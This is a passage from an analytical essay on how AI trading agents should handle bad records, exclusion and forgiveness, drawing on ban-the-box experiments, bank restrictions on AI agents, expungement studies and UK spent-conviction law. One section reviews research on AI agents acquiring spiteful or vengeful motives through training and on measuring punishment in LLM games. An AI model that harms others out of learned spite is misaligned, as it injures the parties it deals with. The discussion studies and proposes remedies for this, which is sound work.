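The minimum does not include trade, credit or a long conversation, and it does not require an agent to believe every claim of an emergency. Suppose a user has said he wants to poison his sister, and then asks what dose of a drug would be dangerous in case she swallows some by accident. The agent can give him the number of a poison control centre without telling him the dose. If his sister really has swallowed something, the centre can help him better than the agent can.

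Honesty is the hardest part of the minimum to defend without exceptions. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a chatbot that pretends to be an elderly woman and keeps phone scammers talking. Daisy deceives the scammers, but they aren't defrauding anyone else during the call. Hooker describes a test from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who thinks lying to a murderer at the door is justified. On Gert's view, someone can break a moral rule impartially if they are willing for everyone to know that this kind of violation is allowed.

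O2 could pass that test, since it publicised what Daisy does. A general assistant that lied to anyone it suspected of cheating would do much worse, because honest users could never be sure it hadn't mistaken them for cheats. So there is a case for an openly announced decoy with a single purpose, but not for letting ordinary agents decide whom they may deceive.

### What employers did when they couldn't see the record

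Records can be so unfair that it may seem better to hide them. Many US states and cities have tried this with "ban the box" laws, which remove the question about criminal convictions from job applications. Employers can still check later in the hiring process. Supporters hoped the laws would help black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a record.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from invented young men for entry-level jobs, mostly at restaurants and shops, in New Jersey and New York City before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. They aimed to send each employer a pair of similar applicants, one with a typically black name and one with a typically white name, and randomly gave half of all applicants a minor felony conviction. They then counted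 callbacks, meaning phone calls or emails asking the applicant to get in touch or come to an interview.

Among employers that asked about convictions, applicants without one got 63% more callbacks, so records clearly did hold people back. The 2016 version of the paper gives these callback rates for employers that had to remove the question:

| Applicant | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
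| White, no record | 13.8% | 15% |
| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11% |
| White, with a record | 8.8% | 15% |
| Black, with a record | 8.4% | 11% |

After the law, employers could no longer see who had a record, so each race has a single rate. White applicants with a record gained the most, and black applicants without one lost.

These raw figures could partly reflect the time of year. Agan and Starr therefore subtracted the changes over the same months at employers that had never asked about convictions. With this adjustment, the advantage of white applicants over similar black applicants grew from 7% to 43%.

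The employers' guesses about who had a record seem to have been inaccurate as well as unfair. In a national survey, 29.4% of black men and 24.7% of white men without a college degree had a conviction between the ages of 18 and 25. If employers had weighted their earlier callback rates for applicants with and without records by these shares, and otherwise ignored race, white applicants would have received only about 2% more callbacks than black applicants. A small difference can decide a close contest between applicants, but that hardly accounts for the actual gap of 43%. Employers also paid little attention to the type of high school credential, which was a much better clue. In the same survey, 43% of young men with a high school equivalency certificate had a conviction by 25, compared with 18% of those with an ordinary diploma.

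The evidence on employment, as distinct from callbacks, is mixed. EconoFact reports that Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found a 5.1% fall in employment among young black men without a college degree. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrects errors in how that study coded the laws. The estimate stays similar in the survey Doleac and Hansen used, but a much larger survey shows no clear effect. A 2024 study by Robert Kaestner and Xufei Wang, summarized by the Cato Institute, found no meaningful effect on less-educated men's employment between 2004 and 2019.

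The laws' benefits for people with records are also uncertain. In *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied a Texas medical centre that voluntarily removed the question about criminal records. People with records were no more likely to get a job offer afterwards, but the data came from one employer and didn't include race. But according to CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*, Terry-Ann Craigie's national study of public employment found that the policies helped people with records, and found no evidence that they led public employers to rely on racial stereotypes.

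Agan and Starr's experiment is still strong evidence about how these employers chose whom to call, even if the laws had little effect on total employment. The law professor Noah Zatz argues that employers' stereotyping is to blame, not the laws. He is right, but a designer who can foresee the stereotyping still has to prevent it.

If a designer hides sellers' records from a purchasing agent, the agent may start to rely on their names or countries. Removing those details too would help, though the agent might find other substitutes. The designer could instead leave the records visible but restrict their use, for example by letting the agent consider only recent violations relevant to the order. Either way, the designer can test the agent as Agan and Starr tested employers, by sending it matched offers that differ in a single detail.

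### Banks that refuse every outside agent

In October 2026 several large US banks restricted outside AI agents as a class. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let them log into customers' accounts or make transactions. Bank of America is limiting their access until it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. JPMorgan Chase said it would keep them out until its own protective tools are ready. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) adds that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them too.

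These agents usually log in with a customer's permission and password. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart, or to know whether an agent has a customer's authorisation or has gone rogue. Banks therefore have no reliable way to connect an agent at the login page with its past conduct. Their problem is like that of the employers who couldn't see applicants' records, except that here no law hides the records.

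A bank that can't tell rogue agents from honest ones can reasonably ban them all. Suppose an agent's visit saves a customer $1 on average, but one visit in 10,000 comes from a rogue agent that takes $20,000. The expected loss is $2 a visit, so the bank does better to refuse every agent. If records let it turn away 95% of the rogue agents and none of the honest ones, the expected loss would fall to 10 cents a visit, and the bank should let the rest in.

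The ban is far less troubling than racial discrimination, because software has no history of oppression and may have no interests at all. But a customer who finds the bank's website hard to use, and relies on an AI assistant to pay bills, loses that help because of what other people's agents might do.

The banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. According to Albu, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo has warned that AI assistants could move customers' idle cash into accounts that pay more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, nearly half of the three banks' combined earnings. Even if the banks apply their rule equally to every outside agent, they benefit from it, just as Hooker's hardworking people benefit from the rule they recommend. JPMorgan and Bank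 of America describe their restrictions as temporary precautions. If the two banks keep the restrictions after they can identify safe agents, protecting customers will no longer explain the policy.

For now, most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money. This limits the harm that any agent can do, so the bank needs to know less about each one. It also prevents agents from building a record of handling payments safely. A developer whose agent has never misused an account gains nothing from its good conduct while banks can't verify it, so the developer has good reason to want a record that banks can read and trust.

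## How conditioning turns into lasting exclusion, and what forgiveness changes

A bank that refuses every outside agent never finds out which ones it could have trusted, and a buyer can make the same mistake with a single seller. After the seals leaked, buyers had good reason to be wary of their seller for a while. But they may still refuse to buy from it years after it has changed its supplier and started testing every batch. Entrenchment means that a bad record keeps leading to bad treatment after the reason for it has gone. It can happen without anyone intending it, and the buyers lose too, because they miss out on sound seals at a good price.

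### A refusal stops the buyer from learning

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect and shows that anyone who repeats what worked and avoids what failed becomes biased against options that at first looked worse than they are.

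Suppose a buyer orders once from each of 100 sellers, all of whom deliver sound goods 80% of the time. About twenty will fail on that first order. If the buyer drops those twenty and keeps ordering from the rest, it will learn that the other eighty succeed about 80% of the time, but it may go on believing that the twenty always fail. Its average estimate across all the sellers is then 64% instead of 80%. A buyer that overrates a bad seller after one sound delivery soon corrects the mistake, because it keeps ordering from that seller.

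Rich and Gureckis (2015) describe the trap the same way in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*: someone avoids an option they wrongly think is bad, and so never gets the information that would correct the belief. Denrell has also used the effect to explain discrimination and in-group bias. After a bad experience, a person can avoid an unfamiliar group more easily than their own family or colleagues.

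Refusing a seller can also make the buyer's existing knowledge of it less useful. In Meyer and Zwiebel's model (*Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, 2007), each acceptance makes later judgements more precise, while each rejection resets the decision-maker's information to a baseline. A buyer that has refused a seller for two years knows little about the seller's present factory, so it has to judge the next offer almost from scratch.

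Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt more slowly, less precisely or with less reliable recall. But the same learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. A purchasing agent could limit the resulting losses by placing an occasional small order with sellers it has stopped using.

### A bad record blocks the way to a good one

Even a buyer willing to change its mind needs to see some good conduct first, and a bad record can make good conduct harder. A seller that loses its customers may no longer be able to pay for the tests that would win them back.

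Sociologists have made a similar claim about crime. According to labelling theory, which Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) made famous, treating someone as a criminal can make further crime more likely, because the person is shut out of ordinary work and company and may come to accept the label.

Florida offers a way to test this, because its judges can withhold a formal felony conviction from people they put on probation, even after a finding of guilt. Those people keep their civil rights and may lawfully say they have no felony conviction. In *The labeling of convicted felons and its consequences for recidivism*, Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007) compared people with and without the formal conviction in a sample of 95,919 men and women. Those with it were significantly more likely to be convicted again within two years. However, judges chose who received the formal conviction, and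 they may have spared people who already seemed likely to do well.

*Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (Mueller-Smith and Schnepel, 2021) largely avoids this problem. In Harris County, Texas, first-time felony defendants who are offered diversion avoid a felony conviction if they complete a period of supervision. The chance of being offered diversion shifted abruptly twice, and defendants just before and just after each shift were otherwise much alike. Over ten years, diversion halved the rate of reoffending and raised quarterly employment by nearly 50%. *Second chance*, Mueller-Smith and Schnepel's summary of the research, adds that the total number of later convictions fell by 75%. An earlier draft reports that the change lasted twenty years.

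The label may not explain all of this. People under supervision also know that another offence could bring back the conviction they avoided, which gives them a reason not to reoffend. But Chicago Booth's *Law and Order and Data* reports that those at the highest risk of reoffending, young Black men with earlier arrests, gained the most. This is a serious problem for the view that the riskiest people should get the fewest second chances.

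### Every buyer refuses the same seller

One buyer's mistake matters much less if the seller can go elsewhere. Suppose there are 10,000 honest sellers and ten large buyers, and each buyer wrongly refuses 5% of the sellers, making 5,000 wrongful refusals. If the buyers judge independently, about 4,000 sellers are refused at least once, but almost certainly none is refused by all ten. If the buyers all use the same model or the same blacklist, they all refuse the same 500 sellers and accept the other 9,500.

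Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is usually a moral problem only when it is repeated widely. An applicant turned down by one employer for a silly reason can still apply to others. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, the applicant may lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. Making the algorithms fair between groups wouldn't necessarily help, since they could still misjudge the same individuals every time.

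*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls this "outcome homogenization" and measures it by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent. On standard fairness tests, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, usually more for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems adapted from the same large pretrained model, and depended on how developers adapted it. Two firms whose agents run on the same model therefore won't always reject the same sellers.

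Buying from different AI companies also doesn't guarantee independent judgements. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

Buyers may not notice any of this, since each one sees only its own refusals. They can also lose from it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that when firms all use the same algorithm, they can choose worse applicants overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. When firms judge separately, one may notice an applicant whom another underrates.

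A single buyer who makes an exception for an excluded seller takes a large risk under shunning, or where agents face sanctions for serving a sanctioned agent. To find mistaken exclusions, a market should at least protect buyers who place small test orders. Unlike private grudges, a shared list lets a seller get an error corrected for every buyer at once, provided that the buyers haven't kept old copies.

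### An urge to punish that outlasts its purpose

So far, the agent has excluded the seller only because of outdated information. An AI agent might also come to value punishment for its own sake, in which case better information wouldn't be enough to end the exclusion.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, consider this possibility in a 2023 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences. Vengefulness is spite towards those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm. An agent that refuses a cheat in order to deter cheating is not vengeful. A vengeful agent would pay to harm the cheat even if the cheat had stopped trading and nobody else would ever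 know. (The report puts retributivism under the same heading, which a retributivist like Moore would resist, since he thinks that justice, and not the harm itself, makes punishment worthwhile.)

Macé and colleagues suggest several ways training could produce such a motive. A reputation for spite can be useful in bargaining, because others give way to an agent that seems willing to bear large losses in a fight. Training that rewards an agent for beating others, instead of for its own score, lets it succeed by harming them. An agent that learns by imitating people may copy their pointless retaliation. A motive that worked in training can also generalise badly.

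Their example of bad generalisation involves grim trigger, the strategy of responding to a single defection by defecting forever. Suppose two agents train together until both always cooperate, each because the other would punish a defection this way. Since neither defects, neither ever carries out the threat, and training never corrects it for being too harsh. The first accidental defection after release would set off a punishment that nobody had tested. A developer could prevent this by deliberately inserting mistakes into training, so that the agents experience the losses their punishments cause.

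The report also recommends rewarding agents for their own results rather than their rank, filtering out vengeful human examples, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* likewise argues against basing prizes on rank in tournaments like Axelrod's. If only the top few programs win prizes, a program can gain by pushing a rival below it.

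A less spiteful agent might be easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues take this risk seriously but expect the effect to be small, partly because other agents often won't know how spiteful their opponent is. They are less sure that anyone can control the motives of an AI whose training has otherwise gone wrong. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, also for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor asks whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive. The answer matters to any firm whose purchasing agent has been cheated, and to find it, researchers would have to separate disproportionate punishment from useful deterrence. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the centre reported that it was narrowing its experimental work to malevolent personas, which are sets of harmful traits that tend to appear together in a model.

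Current models don't show a clear pattern of vengefulness. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to penalise others in their group after seeing what each had contributed. The punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it gave in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12), which is evidence against simple retaliation. But *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found that agents punished a third party 100% of the time unless the researchers gave them distinct personas. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models could wipe out an unfair player's earnings by giving up as many as 9 of their own 10 points, and they gave more weight to emotion than to this loss.

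Models may have learned such behaviour from descriptions of well-known experiments on people, so it doesn't establish that they want anyone to suffer. But where the behaviour came from matters little to the agent subjected to it. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on narrow material can produce wider antisocial traits. A firm that trains its agent to be ruthless with cheats should therefore check how the agent treats everyone else.

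### How long one failure should count

Exclusion can easily become entrenched even when agents apply a rule honestly and keep accurate records. Suppose a buyer can deal with a seller once each round. A reliable seller fails 5% of the time, perhaps because carriers damage its goods, while an unreliable one fails 60% of the time.

If one failure means permanent exclusion, the reliable seller has a 0.95⁵⁰ chance, or about 8%, of surviving 50 dealings. The rule removes unreliable sellers almost at once, but it eventually removes nearly everyone else too.

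Now suppose a failure excludes a seller for only five rounds. The reliable seller averages one failure every 20 dealings, so it is shut out for 5 of every 25 rounds, or 20% of the time. The unreliable seller averages one failure every 1.67 dealings, so it is shut out 75% of the time.

The next table compares several rules. In the last two columns, a good delivery counts as +1 for the buyer and a failure as −2.

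| Exclusion | Reliable seller shut out | Unreliable seller shut out | Buyer's average gain if one seller in five is unreliable | Buyer's average gain if half are unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 1 round after a failure | 5% | 38% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 5 rounds after a failure | 20% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 20 rounds after a failure | 50% | 92% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Permanent after a failure | 100% in the end | 100% in the end | 0 in the end | 0 in the end |
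| 20 rounds after two failures in a row | 5% | 82% | 0.62 | 0.33 |

A longer exclusion protects the buyer better from unreliable sellers but makes the buyer miss more good deliveries from reliable ones. A five-round exclusion is slightly worse for the buyer than no exclusion when most sellers are reliable, but when half are unreliable, it is the best of the rules that respond to a single failure.

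The buyer does better still by waiting for two failures in a row and then acting more firmly. A reliable seller fails twice in a row only once in about 420 dealings, while an unreliable one does so within four or five. This rule therefore shuts out the unreliable seller more of the time than the five-round rule does, and the reliable seller much less. But it would be a bad rule if one failure could kill someone, and a seller who knew the rule could cheat on every second order.

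These figures are for a buyer who cannot replace an excluded seller. If good replacements are plentiful, the buyer loses almost nothing from a permanent ban, and nearly all of the loss falls on the seller. The buyer then has no selfish reason to reconsider, however clearly the seller has improved.

### Whether erasing the record helps

If a bad record causes continued exclusion, removing the record should reduce that exclusion. The best evidence comes from criminal records, and it is less encouraging than reformers had hoped.

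J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, followed people in Michigan who had persuaded a court to set aside a conviction. Within a year, their wages were more than 22% higher than their earlier path would have predicted, mainly because people with little or no work found jobs or steadier ones. Very few committed new crimes. But only 6.5% of people obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible, and those who apply may do so when their lives are improving anyway.

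Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, studied restrictions on access to criminal records that took effect without people having to apply. For jobs paying less than $75,000 a year, US federal law bars background-check companies from reporting charges that are more than seven years old and didn't lead to a conviction. Maryland applies a similar limit to convictions. Agan and colleagues linked court records to tax data and looked for a jump in employment when the seven years ended. They also studied a 2018 Pennsylvania law that automatically sealed charges without a conviction, comparing people whose records the state sealed in the first round with people who missed that round because they owed fines or fees.

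None of these changes improved employment on average, even though the old charges did disappear from view. In data on more than 11 million charges from one large background-check company, no charge without a conviction appeared after seven years. The Pennsylvania law had no effect on employment even though it covered charges as recent as 18 months.

In California, voters reduced some felonies to misdemeanours in 2014, and public defenders then had many records changed without waiting for requests. For many people, the order in which records were changed depended on the first letter of their surname, which is close to random, according to a Cato Institute research brief (2024). *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) found gains among people who had probably requested the change, but none in the larger group who hadn't. Telling a random selection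 of that group about their improved records made no difference either. This suggests that much of the gain in Michigan came from differences between people who applied and people who didn't.

Agan and colleagues think that the harm from a criminal record happens early. Someone who can't get work after a charge soon has a gap in their employment history and has missed the jobs that lead to better ones, and clearing the record years later doesn't undo this. The one notable exception they found fits this explanation. Clearing a record did raise the share of people working through online platforms such as ride-hailing apps, though from a very low base. These platforms check applicants' records but give little weight to their employment history.

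This also helps reconcile the disappointing results with those from Texas, where defendants who avoided a felony conviction did much better. Preventing a bad record seems to achieve more than erasing one later. For AI agents, the benefit of clearing a record depends on what buyers check. A buyer that checks only a score resembles the ride-hailing app, so clearing an old strike could help a seller at once. If the buyer also requires a long run of recent sales, a seller that was shut out for two years will still not qualify.

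### Forgiving, forgetting, excusing and mercy

Forgiving a wrongdoer doesn't require erasing the record of the wrong, though erasure is sometimes described as forgiveness. Philosophers usually take forgiveness to mean that the victim gives up resentment for moral reasons, while still believing the act was wrong and the wrongdoer was to blame. A purchasing agent may feel no resentment, but it can do something similar by ending its sanctions against a seller that lied, without changing its judgement of the lie.

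If the agent had lost the file, it would treat the seller just as well, but only because it had forgotten. If it learned that the seller's supplier had faked the test results, it would excuse the seller, because there would be no culpable wrong to forgive. A marketplace that could fairly suspend the seller for twelve weeks shows mercy if it stops at four, perhaps because the owner is ill. Someone with the authority to punish can show mercy, but forgiveness is primarily the victim's to give, so the marketplace should not declare that the pump-repair firm forgives the seller.

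The agent can forgive the seller and still ask for a deposit. Forgiveness ends the sanction, but the agent should stay cautious for as long as the risk lasts. People who refuse to forgive because they fear being cheated again may be confusing forgiveness with an end to caution. The distinction also partly answers the worry that forgiving is naive, because a buyer that remembers the leaks can watch for the next one.

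Generous tit-for-tat "forgives" only in a limited sense, because it doesn't account for who was at fault. It gives a seller who has completely reformed the same chance as one who has changed nothing.

### Four ways back

The simplest way to restore someone's standing is to let penalties expire. If a strike lapses after 90 days, the person doesn't have to persuade anyone that they've reformed, and the service doesn't need staff to judge whether they have. But a patient cheat can wait out the penalty, so expiry works best for minor violations, where restoring the wrong person does little harm.

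Probation produces better evidence because it lets people act under supervision. A marketplace could let the seller take small orders, hold the payments until the buyers have tested the goods, and raise the limit after each success. The Texas programme worked roughly this way. Probation also avoids the hot stove effect, but someone has to bear the risk of the early orders. If all buyers benefit from the information these orders produce, it is fair for the marketplace to insure the buyers who place them.

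An apology can show that a wrongdoer knows what went wrong, but apologizing is easy, especially for a language model. An apology is more credible if it requires a sacrifice. Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe found that people see such apologies as more sincere.

A defector also has to give up enough to be forgiven that cheating and apologising isn't profitable. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points compared with mutual cooperation, and its partner loses 3. If the defector must give its partner 1 point to be forgiven, it still comes out ahead. Giving 3 would make up the partner's whole loss and leave the defector worse off than if it had cooperated. If partners notice only half of all defections, the defector has to give at least 4 each time it is caught to remove the expected gain, which is more than the partner lost.

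Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether apologies between AI agents predict cooperation. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's message, and then asked both for their next move. In one experiment, an apologising agent could also take on some of the other's penalty points as compensation. These are the results after one agent had defected against a cooperator:

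| Model | Apologies with compensation | Both agents cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Mistral always paid and almost never got cooperation in return. In 17 of its 30 trials, the apologising agent cooperated but the recipient defected. Claude's agents reached mutual cooperation more often after an apology without compensation (9 times out of 16) than after one with it. Because the agents chose whether to pay, the results can't show what compensation caused, but they do show that payments from different models can't be read in the same way.

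Apologies were no more reliable. When compensation was not available, Mistral apologised every time it had cooperated and its partner had defected, although it had nothing to apologise for. When the models saw only the latest round, all 30 of these trials ended with both agents defecting. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for their own defection, but their partners cooperated only 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini. An agent that sincerely changes course may still not get a second chance if its partner disregards every apology.

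Repair deals with the harm itself. The seller can refund the forty seals, pay for the damage the leaks caused, and fix whatever led it to ship them. Unlike an apology, a refund helps the buyer even if the seller is insincere. But a rich seller can refund more easily than a poor one, and a refund is weak evidence about the next batch. A new testing machine, or a developer's correction to the model that made up the test results, is better evidence. An agent deciding whether to resume trade should give such fixes more weight than the warmth of the apology.

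### Spent convictions and the right to erasure

British law has combined expiry with a limit on how others may use a record since the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974. After a set period without another conviction, most convictions become "spent". The person can then usually answer "no" when an employer or insurer asks about convictions. These are the main periods for adults in England and Wales, as reformed in October 2023:

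| Sentence | When the conviction becomes spent |
|---|---|
| Fine | 1 year after conviction |
| Community order | When the order ends |
| Prison, up to 1 year | 1 year after the sentence ends |
| Prison, more than 1 year and up to 4 | 4 years after the sentence ends |
| Prison, more than 4 years | 7 years after the sentence ends, except for certain serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences |

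A life sentence never becomes spent, and a new conviction during the waiting period can extend that period. Waiting periods depend on the length of the sentence, so they reflect the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk of reoffending.

Police and courts can still see spent convictions, and employers filling certain jobs, such as work with children, can ask about some of them. The same conviction can therefore affect a job application to a school but not one to a warehouse. An AI marketplace could copy this by letting buyers of safety-critical parts see an old failure that it hides from buyers of packing tape.

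The right to erasure, in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, goes further. People can ask an organisation to delete their personal data if, for example, it no longer needs the data for the purpose it originally had. The organisation can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim or for freedom of expression.

In 2018 the High Court in London applied both ideas to two businessmen, known as NT1 and NT2, who wanted Google to stop listing reports of their spent convictions. The court treated a spent conviction as a strong reason for removal, but not automatically enough. It ordered Google to remove the links about NT2, who had admitted his guilt and shown remorse, and whose past was no longer much use in judging the risk of dealing with him. It refused NT1's request, since he had shown no remorse and was still in business,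 where the information could help people who dealt with him.

Only human beings have these rights. A sole trader may be able to have an old complaint erased, but a company or an AI agent can't use Article 17 to erase its own record. A marketplace that wants to let companies and agents return after being excluded has to provide for that in its own rules.

### When the memory is permanent

Human forgetfulness protected people from lasting exclusion without anyone planning it, because a buyer with a poor memory will sometimes retry a seller that a buyer with a perfect memory would avoid forever. AI agents can schedule such retries, with small orders, instead of losing data at random.

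A permanent record can also help someone with a bad past. It can include the refund, the new testing machine and the two hundred sound deliveries since, where a human buyer might remember only the leaks. It can also include the reason for a penalty, so that a later agent can check whether the reason still applies, which it can't do if the entry is only "blocked". If the entry is "blocked until an independent test shows no leaks", the seller knows how to return, and any copy of the agent can lift the block without asking whoever imposed it.

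The entry is hard to delete once other agents have copied it. The marketplace may remove a complaint while fifty buyers keep it in their own files, and an entry on a public blockchain can't be removed. A model may also have learned about an incident from its training data. Deleting the original web page doesn't change the model, and researchers are still looking for reliable ways to remove one fact from a trained model without damaging the rest. When a record can't be reliably deleted, the practical choice is to restrict its use. Each copy can include the entry's expiry date, and a buyer can test whether its agent ignores expired entries by giving it two identical offers, one from a seller with an expired failure and one from a seller with no failures.
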